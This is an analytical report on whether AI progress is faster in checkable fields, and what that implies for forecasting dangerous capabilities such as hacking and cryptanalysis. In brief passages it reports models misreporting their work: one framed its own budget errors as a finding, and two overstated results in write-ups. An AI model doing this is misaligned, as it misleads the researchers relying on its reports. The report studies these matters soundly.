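In October 2026, Epoch AI tested whether AI could do the jobs of Epoch's staff. Six models each attempted 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers, and research design. Each model had its own workspace, a Google account, and about as much background information as a new employee. It got one attempt per task and no human help (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

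In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded the results with rubrics based on what they expect of employees. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led, satisfying 65 percent of the rubric items on average. That figure may overstate how close they were to doing the job, because the items they satisfied may have been the easier ones, and Epoch would have rejected or revised all of the work. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was studying too small a budget, so 22 percent of their runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models.

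The models did better at coding and data analysis than at designing experiments or picking up a visual style from examples. This comparison is more informative than one between unrelated benchmarks because the same organization set the standard for all the tasks.

Epoch AI ran another round in November. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that none of six recent models met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analyzing a data center. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on first attempts and had trouble identifying the key findings. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent, although the two score about the same on Epoch's general index.

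The best score rose by 17 points in about a month. The two rounds may not be strictly comparable, and OpenAI's best model did not improve between them. A model can fail every task and still be improving quickly, so such failures aren't evidence of slow growth.

METR's November update also included tasks that rely heavily on judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's researchers did not consider any of the new AI tests designed by models useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, who studied flawed checks with Stroebl, said he was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks. These results show a gap between kinds of work, but without scores for older models, they don't show whether it is growing.

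METR (2026) reached a similarly mixed verdict on an unreleased version of Claude Mythos 5.2. It found the model "a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks", but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. METR based its assessment partly on information from Anthropic, which also had a chance to edit the summary.

Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) describes another test, in which two models tried to invent a better way of training AI. Epoch AI compared their methods with a recent human-devised method that the models had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 2 percent, despite thousands of dollars of experiments. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the human method.

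It is hard to say whether this failure happened in a checkable field. The gain from a training method is a number, so people have little reason to disagree about whether the method worked. But each experiment takes time and money, so a model can't make thousands of attempts as it can with a short program. The result supports Wei's view that speed matters as well as objectivity, but it could also mean that inventing a good method is hard.

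### Tests of professional work

Benchmarks for office and creative work are a further test because they use different methods of grading. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed three of them in February:

| Test | Work | Average time for a person | Grading | Top score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Tasks from 44 occupations, mostly research and writing | 7 hours | Experts compare the result with a person's | 74% |
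| APEX-Agents | Investment banking, consulting and corporate law | 2 hours | A language model applies a rubric | 30% |
| Remote Labor Index | Freelance projects, such as video and product design | 29 hours | Experts compare the result with a person's | 4% |

Experts graded both the test with the highest scores and the test with the lowest, so the type of grading does not predict which test is hardest. Other differences matter more. APEX-Agents deliberately made its tasks harder for models and filled its folders with irrelevant files. The freelance projects took much longer and often called for design software that the models could not run. GDPval also counted ties with the human expert as successes.

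Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* now lists a top score of 75.5 percent on APEX-Agents. The company has updated the test since February, so the rise from 30 percent may not be an exact measure of improvement. If most of the rise is real, AI has improved very fast at professional work where a model can check the answer against a list of facts.

The pass mark can make a large difference too. On a set of 50 professional tax assignments, the best model passes only 10.8 percent of attempts, according to Surge AI's *HANDBOOK.md Agents*, but a pass requires 95 percent of the rubric. Suppose a rubric has 20 items, so that a model needs 19 to pass, and the model's mistakes are independent:

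| Chance of satisfying each item | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 80% | 7% |
| 90% | 39% |
| 98% | 94% |

A model that gets about 82 percent of the items right would pass one attempt in ten. Epoch AI reports the average share of items right instead, so the same quality of work could score 82 percent on one test and 10 percent on the other. Progress from 80 to 98 percent of the items would also look modest as an average share but very large as a pass rate.

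### Forecasting, games and cars

Forecasting is the most important exception to the pattern. Forecasters weigh incomplete evidence, and nobody can judge a forecast made in May about August until August. Yet AI has caught up with professionals. Metaculus, a forecasting website, compared teams of ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots on questions from May to August 2026. Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026) reports that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. In spring 2025 they had led by 20 points.

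In September 2026, AI systems also took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines. No AI had won it before, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026).

These results contradict the simple claim that AI improves slowly wherever answers can't be checked until much later. They are less of a problem for the more careful claim that AI improves slowly where developers can't score many answers quickly and reliably. Once an event has happened, a computer can score any number of forecasts of it in moments, and people rarely disagree about the outcome. Developers also don't have to wait months for new outcomes, because they can test a model on past questions, as long as its training data ends before the answers became known. So forecasting may be easier to train for than it appears, and easier than work such as choosing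 a research direction, where people may still disagree years later about whether the choice was right.

Progress can differ even when the score is equally clear, as two games show. In six months, the best models went from struggling to beat the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning more than 90 percent of games at its basic difficulty. Mantell and Stewart report that the models also did fairly well at its 2026 sequel, which they knew less about. At the original's hardest setting, the best model won 20 percent of games, compared with an estimated 85 percent for top human players.

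Results were less impressive on EBR-bench, a benchmark that uses a complex board game to test whether AI can improve at a hard task by attempting it. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) suggests that models struggle to learn from this experience. A clear score can help developers train the next model even if it doesn't help the current model learn while it plays.

Automated driving has improved more slowly than any field with a published time horizon. A car's serious mistakes are usually obvious, but good cars make them so rarely that a reliable estimate of how often they happen can take a very large number of miles. Cars also run on limited hardware and have to cope with physical conditions that a programmer can ignore. The slow progress fits the idea that slow feedback holds a field back, but the limited hardware and physical conditions could also explain it.

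### Growth rates by field

The broadest comparison is METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), which used nine existing benchmarks instead of running new experiments. METR estimated how long each benchmark's tasks would take people, then found the time horizon that best fitted each model's published scores. Where only an overall score was available, it assumed that success falls with task length at the same rate as on its own tasks. Under that assumption, doubling a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8, so a model has a 35 percent chance of completing a task twice as long as its horizon.

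The hacking figures come from separate studies that used the same general method. AISI's February 2026 estimate covers the period since late 2024 and applies to tasks that models complete with 80 percent reliability within a limit of 2.5 million tokens. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, tested models with the help of ten security professionals and estimated a doubling every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

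| Field | Doubling time | Growth in a year | Published by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics contests, to 2025 | About 3 months | 16-fold | METR |
| Software and research tasks, 2024 to 2025 | About 4 months | 8-fold | METR |
| Longer software and research tasks, 2026 | About 3.6 months | 10-fold | Faisal, on METR's update |
| Hacking, late 2024 to February 2026 | 4.7 months | 6-fold | AISI |
| Hacking, since 2024 | 5.7 months | 4-fold | Lyptus Research |
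| Tesla's self-driving software, to 2025 | About 20 months | 1.5-fold | METR |

AI's hacking ability appears to have grown somewhat more slowly than its ability at other software work, although a flag is at least as easy to check as most programs. The difference is uncertain because the studies used different tasks, reliability levels and compute limits. AISI's figure probably also understates growth over the spring, since later models exceeded it.

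METR found that time horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and mathematics, but grew at a similar rate. One likely cause of the gap was clumsy use of the mouse, which the benchmark's creators blamed for 75 percent of the failures they examined.

These growth rates don't directly test whether checkable fields have advanced faster, because almost every field in the table has an automatic check. METR chose its own software tasks partly because they could be checked automatically. The slow growth in driving is suggestive, but driving is only one field and is unusual in many other ways, so it isn't enough to show that checkable work advances faster than judgment-heavy work. Nobody has published a comparable growth rate over several years for research planning, design or legal advice.

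Percentages on ordinary benchmarks are a poor substitute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a 2025 paper by Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, offers a partial solution by putting the ability of models and the difficulty of benchmarks on one scale. Epoch's index uses this formula, where *C* is the model's ability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and α is how sharply scores rise with ability:

predicted score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α × (*C* − *D*)))

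Suppose a model scores 5 percent on two benchmarks from different fields, and its ability then rises by three units. If α is 1 for the first benchmark and 0.5 for the second, the scores rise to 51 percent and 19 percent respectively. The second field would appear to be improving slowly, although the same rise in ability produced both scores.

Epoch AI also publishes indices for mathematics, software and cybersecurity, but its *Domain-specific ECI* explains that the method forces them all to rise at the same overall pace as the general index. The indices can therefore show that a model is unusually good at mathematics for its general level, but not whether AI has improved faster at mathematics than at software.

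The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that AI capability has no good scale of measurement. Doubling a benchmark score doesn't mean doubling the ability, because a model that scores zero on a programming test may still have some ability to program. Celsius has the same limitation: ten degrees is not twice as hot as five, because zero degrees is not the absence of heat. Time horizons help because hours are a real unit, but an extra hour may add more difficulty in one field than in another. Comparisons of growth between fields therefore support only rough conclusions, such as that AI has improved much faster at software than at driving.

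### General ability

Each field might improve because models are becoming more capable in general, rather than because its own results can be checked. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Epoch AI compared how different benchmarks rank the same models and found a median correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories and 0.79 between those in the same category, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

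Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that a single component accounts for about half the variation in its benchmark scores, and describes two possible reasons. In a "deep" world, many tasks depend on one underlying ability, so improving it makes a model better at all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want them all and developers work on them all at once.

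The correlations don't measure how fast each field improves. Suppose every new model is better than the last at both mathematics and writing, but mathematics improves ten times as fast. The two fields would still rank the models in the same order, giving a correlation of 1. Epoch also warns that benchmarks covering many years will tend to agree because old models are worse at nearly everything. And since most benchmarks are easy to score, agreement among them is weak evidence about work that can't be checked automatically.

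A better test is to remove training in one field and see how much ability remains. Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, removed cyberattack material from the training of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026), this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent. The previous model had scored 33 percent, so the new one kept about five sixths of the improvement (48 of 57.5 points) without that material.

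This is good evidence that skills carry over between fields. But hacking is closely related to programming, which has many automatic checks, and Moonshot may have missed some relevant material. The result suggests that a model can improve in a field without being trained on it specifically, but it doesn't suggest that training on programs would improve a model's legal advice or choice of research questions nearly as much.

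### Data, money and developers' priorities

Progress also depends on what companies choose to work on. Mathematics and software are both easy to check, but different models often lead in the two fields. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 170 on Epoch's mathematics index and 164 on its software index. Fable 5.1 scored 167 on software, despite a lower general score.

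Epoch AI found that most generations of Claude did better at software than their general capability would predict. Earlier versions lagged in mathematics, though later ones may have narrowed the gap. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* attributes this pattern to Anthropic's focus on coding agents and presents it as modest evidence for a contingent world. A company with different priorities might have produced different strengths from the same automatic checks.

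Tests also tend to favour commercially valuable work. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 206 tasks in 11 fields, including cybersecurity, law and biology. They chose fields where they expected advanced AI to have the greatest effect, and left out government and real estate. That choice makes sense for buyers, but the results reveal little about progress on work that few people pay AI to do. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall despite doing badly at software engineering, so a high overall score can hide a weakness in a checkable field.

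Checkability may attract investment, but companies also build better automatic tests for coding partly because coding is valuable. Fields also differ in the data available. For example, the internet contains relatively few complete records of how experts chose between research projects.

### What the selection of tests hides

Wei notes that a benchmark is unlikely to become popular if its answers are hard to check, so AI could be improving just as fast at work that requires judgment, with fewer benchmarks to measure it. METR also raises the possibility that people choose benchmark subjects where they expect progress in the following months.

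Sometimes the selection works in the other direction. A new test attracts more attention if the best models do badly on it, so the hardest open-ended tasks may be better known than the ones models can already do. Epoch AI removed a basic chart-making task from its trial because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch AI's staff now partly automate that step. Adding one perfect score to 11 tasks that average 65 percent would raise the average only to 68 percent. But if a test's creators replace every task that AI masters, its scores could stay level for years while models took over more of the work.

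METR graded the same AI work in two ways, which reduces one source of selection. It reports that success rates are substantially lower when people judge the whole result than when the work is scored automatically. Zhang and colleagues found much the same with patches. Differences between fields can't explain the drop, because both grades are for the same work. But neither comparison shows whether success rates under the two grading methods grow at different speeds.

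Records from real work avoid the bias toward tasks that are convenient to use as tests. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared figures for AI use inside OpenAI and Google with time horizons he extrapolated from benchmarks. At 80 percent reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than he had extrapolated.

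This is some of the only evidence about growth on work that wasn't chosen for being easy to score, and it supports the view that benchmarks exaggerate progress. But it covers only four months at one company, and the figures may be based on different definitions of a successful task. Unlike benchmarks, real work also depends on earlier conversations, unfamiliar internal software and other people, any of which could slow a model down even if its output could be checked automatically.

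### What would separate the explanations

All three explanations predict fast progress in programming, which is easy to check, valuable and close to what models are generally good at. They differ on less typical work:

| Explanation | Easily checked task that developers neglect | Valuable task that needs judgment | Effect of adding a good automatic check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkability | Fast progress once anyone trains on it | Slow progress | Large |
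| General ability | Progress in step with other fields | Progress in step with other fields | Small |
| Data and money | Slow progress | Fast progress | Small, unless it attracts investment |

If the pattern comes from how the fields are measured, their growth rates should become more similar once the same people grade every field in the same way. Several explanations could be partly right. For example, general ability may raise performance in every field, while automatic checks raise it further in some.

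A fair test would start with samples of ordinary work from several fields, chosen before anyone knew how models would perform. Some tasks should be easy to check but commercially unimportant, and others valuable but hard to judge. Skilled people would do the same tasks to show how long they take and to provide answers for comparison. Experts would then grade human and AI answers without knowing which was which, even in fields where answers can be checked automatically. The tasks would have to stay private so that companies could not train on them, and tasks that models had mastered would stay in the test.

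Such a test needs far more tasks than most current trials have. Suppose two models each attempt 100 pass-or-fail tasks in each of two fields and pass about half. Chance alone could make one field appear to improve up to about 20 percentage points more than the other. With 11 tasks per field, that margin is almost 60 points. Giving both models the same tasks would reduce these margins somewhat.

Researchers could get results without waiting years, because many models from 2024 and 2025 are still available. A laboratory could run these and the latest models on the same new tasks and have the same experts grade all the answers. This would also keep the experts' standards from rising as the models improve.

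Comparing growth across fields would show only whether it differs, not whether checking caused the difference, since easily checked fields might also have received more money. To isolate the effect of checking, researchers could train two copies of one model on the same problems with the same amount of computing, rewarding one with an automatic check and the other with expert ratings. They would then test both on new problems, including some from fields in which neither had trained. If the automatically rewarded copy did better only on work like its training problems, checkability would explain much of the unevenness. If both copies improved equally everywhere, general ability would be the better explanation.

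## What this means for forecasting dangerous capabilities

Since before DARPA's first final, people have been predicting what automated hacking systems would do, and enough time has passed to score some of those predictions.

### Forecasts from 2015 to 2018

In August 2015, Defense One (2015) collected opinions on how soon machines could compete with human hackers. One observer who had worked at a university security center estimated that a machine would beat a human in seven to ten years. Michael Bilzor, an instructor at the US Naval Academy, was more doubtful because finding exploits was "so much an art form right now."

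The observer's estimate was 2022 to 2025. In the AI vs Human contest of March 2025, the best agents finished ahead of most human teams, which suggests that the estimate was about right for an ordinary team. It was too early for the best people, since a human team still beat every AI team at NeuroGrid that November.

Mike Walker, who ran the first contest for DARPA, made an easier forecast. He told DARPA (2016) that any finish for Mayhem above last place at DEF CON "would be shocking," and Mayhem came last. He also hoped that automation "may someday" give defenders a fair fight, but he gave no date. That same week, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, warned that automated hacking was dangerous (Morris, 2016, *Automated Hacking Dangerous, Warns Electronic Frontier Foundation*). Nearly nine years later, Potter, Guo and colleagues reviewed benchmarks and research, surveyed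 experts, and concluded that AI was further ahead in attack than in defense (2025, *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape*). Their study came out before the 2025 final, which rewarded repair.

The security writer Bruce Schneier guessed after the 2016 contest that AI would routinely beat human hackers in about a decade. In *Robot Hacking Games* (2022), he wrote that he had no idea whether this was still on track. His date now looks fairly accurate, at least for contests below the top level. But he had expected AI to improve every year, while automatic exploitation actually improved slowly until language models arrived. Anyone who extrapolated in 2022 from the previous five years would have postponed the date just before progress sped up.

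Two publications from 2018 were right about the direction of progress, but the accuracy of their timing is hard to judge. Ji and colleagues predicted that machines would find, exploit and repair flaws on a large scale, but didn't say when. They called repair the most difficult part because it requires a deep understanding of what a program means. That has held up well, since many of the patches that passed every test in 2025 turned out to be wrong. In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) considered technologies that existed or were plausible within five years, and expected attackers to use AI for automated hacking. The first well-known results with language-model agents came in 2024, a year after that period ended.

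### Forecasts from 2025 and 2026

Expectations of AI hacking ability in 2025 were often too low. The AI agents in Palisade's two tournaments performed "much better than expected," according to The Decoder. Between November 2025 and February 2026, the UK institute AISI cut its estimate of how long hacking ability takes to double from eight months to 4.7. If ability doubled every 4.7 months, a forecast that assumed eight would be too low by a factor of two after about 11 months. Claude Mythos Preview then performed well above the trend.

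Those estimates can at least be checked against what happens, but many recent warnings are harder to score. Axios reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies had warned in August 2026 that organizations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks. If no disaster follows, that could be because the warning was wrong or because it persuaded people to prepare.

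In November 2026 the chief of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) forecast AI-powered attacks on the country's critical infrastructure within two years, according to NCSC's *Cyber chief*. By 2028 most attackers will probably use AI for something, even if only to write emails, so whether the forecast comes true will depend on how much of an attack AI must carry out for it to count as AI-powered.

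### Which dangerous capabilities are easy to check?

If checkability helps to predict progress, forecasters should expect dangerous capabilities to arrive sooner when their results are easier to check. One capability to expect sooner is cryptanalysis, the search for weaknesses in the mathematics that keeps data private and proves who sent it. The table orders five capabilities roughly from easiest to hardest to check.

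| Capability | Best available check | Time for one check | What the check leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software intrusion | The system produces a flag | Seconds | Whether it would work on a well-defended target |
| Cryptanalysis | The attack recovers a secret key, or experts read the argument | Hours, or weeks | Whether an attack on a weakened version extends to the full one |
| Persuasion | People state their opinion before and after a conversation | Minutes | Whether the change lasts or affects what they do |
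| Biological work | A laboratory procedure works | Days to weeks | Whether the same person could complete a whole project |
| Long operations against defenders | The attacker reaches the goal before anyone stops it | Weeks to months | Which decisions made the difference |

Persuasion is easier to measure than it sounds. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had almost 77,000 people discuss political issues with 19 language models and recorded how far their opinions moved. Training models specifically to persuade made them up to 51 percent more persuasive, a bigger effect than tailoring arguments to each person had. So developers can train for persuasion much as they train for programming, although each measurement needs a human participant. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their statements less accurate,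 as one would expect if the reward depends on changed opinions and not on accuracy.

In biology, the quick and slow checks have produced different results. The Virology Capabilities Test (2025) consists of written questions about practical problems in virus laboratories. OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8 percent on it, while expert virologists averaged 22.1 percent on questions chosen to match their specialties. A reader of that result might have expected models to turn beginners into competent laboratory workers.

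*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) tested this directly. Between June and August 2025, 153 beginners attempted laboratory tasks, some with language models and the internet and others with the internet alone. The core series of tasks was completed by 5.2 percent of the people with models and 6.6 percent of those without, a difference that could easily be chance. The people with models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The best estimate was that models multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

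The trial is better evidence about laboratory work than the written test, but so few people finished that it could have missed a fairly large effect. It was also slow, and developers had replaced the models it tested by the time the results came out in February 2026.

There is even less evidence on long operations against defenders. AISI's simulated networks test whether a model can complete a long series of steps, but a person defending a real network can change passwords, disconnect machines or set traps. The collegiate defense contests include live opponents but last only hours or days. Potter and colleagues found that agents from early 2025 struggled with flexible planning, which long operations need. Agents from late 2026 are far stronger, but nobody has published a comparable trial of them against people defending a network for months.

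### The attack on HAWK

Language models went from being unable to break even the most basic ciphers to being strong at cryptanalysis within about a year, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses*, published on July 28, 2026.

The main result concerned HAWK, a method for making digital signatures, which let a computer check that a message or website is authentic. Most signature methods now in use would fail against a large quantum computer, so the US standards institute, NIST, has been choosing replacements, called post-quantum methods. HAWK was a candidate and had survived two years of expert review.

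Claude Mythos Preview found a better attack on HAWK in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. The attack effectively halved HAWK's key strength. For the smallest version, it cut the estimated work from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remained impractical to attack, and nobody was using HAWK to protect real data. Its designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (September 2026).

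The attack did not break the larger versions of HAWK, but it was still very damaging, as the cryptographer Matthew Green explains in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026). Doubling the key size would have restored the lost strength but made HAWK slower and bulkier, and efficiency was the main reason to want it. Green adds that the attack needed no fundamentally new mathematics, only a more thorough use of known tools. Many attempts and a reliable check should help most with this kind of work.

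The attack on HAWK was also easy to check. It ran in a few hours against a weakened version that HAWK's designers had published as a challenge, so anyone could run the code and see whether it recovered the key.

Anthropic's second result, on AES, was much harder to check. AES is the most widely used method for encrypting data with a shared key. It scrambles data in ten or more rounds, and researchers often study versions with fewer rounds to estimate the full version's safety margin. Mythos Preview improved the best attack of its kind on a seven-round version by a factor of 200 to 800, though the attack is still far too slow for anyone to run. The model found the improvement in about a week, but two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was right.

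Both results came from the same model and cost about the same, so "cryptanalysis" is too broad a category for a forecast. Attacks that can be run belong near the top of the scale, next to software intrusion, while theoretical improvements belong much lower. Computer-verifiable proofs would help with theoretical improvements, but as Green points out, experts still have to confirm that the theorem states the right claim.

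The gap is partly reassuring, because an attack that nobody can run does no direct harm. But a theoretical weakness may be the first step toward a practical one, and people can check only a few of the possible weaknesses that models produce.

### The December 2026 disclosures

Anthropic ended its July article by asking how researchers should react if a model found a weakness in cryptography already in use, and left the question to universities, governments and industry. The company had to answer it within little more than four months.

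On December 2, three US agencies announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use." In their joint statement, which the National Security Agency (NSA) published, they judged that there was no "immediate and widespread threat." That day, the NSA separately told operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum methods, according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026).

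The two messages are compatible, although Kobie (2026) noted in *Confused by warnings?* that they seemed to conflict. A weakness that threatens few people this month can still be a good reason to hurry, because replacing cryptography across a large organization takes years, and an attacker can record encrypted messages now and read them once a method improves.

Anthropic had added to the confusion two days earlier by publishing a theoretical quantum attack on the newer standards. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, called the secret discovery new and valid. He told journalists that it was separate from Anthropic's attack and concerned algorithms in current use. NIST (2026) said it remained confident in its post-quantum standards but urged organizations to adopt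 them faster.

Anthropic and OpenAI identified themselves on December 5. In a joint statement published by Anthropic (2026), they said that researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the mathematics, so they have always existed, and fixing a program's code will not remove them. The companies did not name the algorithms or disclose their methods. Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048...* (December 2026) cites a Financial Times report that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance. Both companies moved the deadline for replacing their own cryptography from several years away to the first half of 2027.

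Outsiders cannot test these claims the way they could test the HAWK attack. The best public evidence that the discovery is real is the NCSC's confirmation and the cost of the companies' hurried replacement. The NCSC learned of the discovery from its American partner, so its confirmation may not be fully independent. It is also unclear from the statement whether the two companies found the same weakness. If they did, other groups with similar models could probably find it too.

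Secrecy is sensible here, but it makes forecasting harder. The companies are also withholding the exact dates of their discoveries, so outsiders can't plot them over time. Public results may therefore lag furthest behind real ability where that ability is most dangerous. A forecaster who counted only published attacks would still rank HAWK, which nobody used, as the high point.

The 2025 safety frameworks from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which list the dangerous capabilities each company will test for and the safeguards each capability requires, had no separate category for cryptanalysis. It could fall under cybersecurity, but the usual definitions of that category concern breaking into systems. Someone can find a weakness in a cipher without breaking into anything, and that weakness may affect every system that uses the cipher. The companies say they do check models' cryptographic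 skills before release. After the HAWK result, Anthropic also helped three universities build CryptanalysisBench, a public test with many ciphers.

The scale of checkability could have helped developers notice the gap. An attack that recovers a key is about as easy to check as a captured flag, and AI was already improving very quickly at mathematics. Developers could use the scale to look for other harmful tasks that are quick to check but have no test yet.

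### An operation with four steps

Success at a checkable task may still be weak evidence about harm, because most harmful operations need several abilities. Suppose an AI system attempts an operation in four steps, each depending on the one before. The first is breaking into a system, which a computer can check. The next two are fairly routine. The last is reaching the goal before defenders notice, which takes judgment. For illustration, assume the steps have success rates of 0.95, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2.

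| Change | Calculation | Chance that the operation succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.2 | 15% |
| The first step becomes perfect | 1 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.2 | 16% |
| The last step rises to 0.6 | 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.6 | 46% |

A forecaster who tracks only the first step of an attack could overreact to a perfect score on an intrusion benchmark, even though it raises the attack's chance of success by just one percentage point. The forecaster could also miss a much larger change, because the benchmark would stay at 100 percent even if the last step improved enough to triple that chance.

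The checkable step is the right one to watch when it is the weakest. If the first step succeeded 5 percent of the time, the whole operation would succeed less than 1 percent of the time, and raising that step's success rate to 95 percent would raise the operation's to 15 percent. This may have been the situation for software intrusion before 2024. As models become very good at breaking in, a benchmark that measures this step becomes less useful as a warning.

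An attacker with a low chance of success per operation can still do harm. Ten independent operations, each with a 15 percent chance of success, would produce at least one success about 80 percent of the time, though in practice a failed operation may alert other defenders.

### When people supply the judgment

The example assumes that AI does everything, but an attacker could use AI for the first step and skilled people for the last. If those people succeed 60 percent of the time, the whole operation succeeds 46 percent of the time, even if the model's judgment doesn't improve. On this view, a model that is good only at the checkable step may be enough for serious harm, because skilled people can do the planning it does badly.

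The cryptographic results support this argument because people contributed so little to them. The researcher who worked on HAWK was trained in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in that branch of cryptography, and mostly helped organize the model's work. On AES, the model at first refused to try, on the grounds that improvement was impossible. The researcher judged that the problem was worth more effort and, during the three days in which the model found the main idea, sent it three short messages telling it to keep going and aim higher. None of them contained technical advice.

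Judgment during an attack on a defended network is probably harder to supply, because it requires people who know how defenders behave, and there are few of them. AI can still make each of those people more dangerous by freeing them from other work. If finding a way in used to take a specialist three weeks and now takes a day, the same specialist can attempt many more operations or plan each one better.

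The argument is therefore strongest for governments and organized criminals, who already employ skilled people, and weaker for someone acting alone. Harm also won't necessarily follow as soon as models solve the checkable step. Defenders can use the same models, and five days after the fixes for the October 2026 PHP flaws came out, there were no reports of mass exploitation.

Forecasters should estimate separately what AI can do alone, with a beginner and with an expert. The biology trial tested only beginners. A similar trial for experts would compare those who have a model with those who don't, and would need fewer people if experts succeed more often than beginners do.

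### How developers set thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer promises stronger safeguards. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two such levels for cybersecurity, High and Critical. High covers models that remove existing obstacles to large-scale attacks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that a Critical model, given the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws and exploit them "across many well-protected systems" without a person guiding each step.

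Developers gather evidence with benchmarks, simulated networks and outside testers, and then decide whether a model meets the definition. Many of the tests are automatic, but developers still have to judge how many systems count as "many" and which ones are well protected. The reported date for crossing a threshold is therefore the date on which the developer decided the model had crossed it.

OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. On August 7 it announced that it "cannot rule out" Critical ability in its next model, Astra, and was pausing some work (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*). On September 1 it concluded that Astra was its first Critical model. Two days later it released the model as GPT-6 Astra, with protections that OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes as significantly strengthened.

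The two levels were seven months apart, which left little time for a slow test between them. The biology trial took about that long from its first sessions to its published results. OpenAI warned about biology much earlier, and recalls that its models were already approaching the High level there in June 2025. Biology is harder to check than hacking, so models do not simply approach thresholds in order of how easy each field is to check. Each developer also chooses how much ability a level requires, and a High level may be easier to reach in one field than in another.

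The rules changed while Astra was approaching the limit. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported on August 18 that the company was revising its framework and that new monitoring added about 20 percent to computing costs. A company may have good reasons to revise its rules after an incident, but forecasters who predict when a model will reach "Critical" need to specify which version of the definition they are using.

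Caution can hinder defenders too. OpenAI acknowledged that limiting Astra's strongest cyber abilities would also prevent some legitimate work on finding and fixing flaws, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). A developer that sets a threshold too low may keep a useful tool from the people who maintain software.

Google DeepMind tries to leave room for error by setting alert thresholds below the capability levels it considers dangerous. In 2025, it reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached an alert threshold for cybersecurity but not the dangerous level itself.

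AISI measures what models can do and publishes some of the results, but developers decide what their own thresholds require. AISI has the advantage of not selling the models it tests, but its simulated networks, even the hardest, are already too easy for the latest models.

### What to test first and how often

Developers should generally test a capability more often if its results can be checked automatically. Automatic tests cost little to run, and the abilities they measure can grow a great deal between tests. If the length of hacking tasks that AI can complete doubles every 4.7 months, it grows about 2.4-fold in six months but only 1.2-fold in one. A developer who tests twice a year could therefore see a model go, from one test to the next, from comfortably below a limit to well above it.

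The same arithmetic suggests how far below the dangerous level to set an alert. Suppose a developer tests every three months and needs two more months to build safeguards. Ability could slightly more than double in those five months, so the alert should come at less than half the dangerous level. The margin should be larger if ability might jump suddenly, as it did in spring 2026, or if the test gave the model too few attempts or too small a budget.

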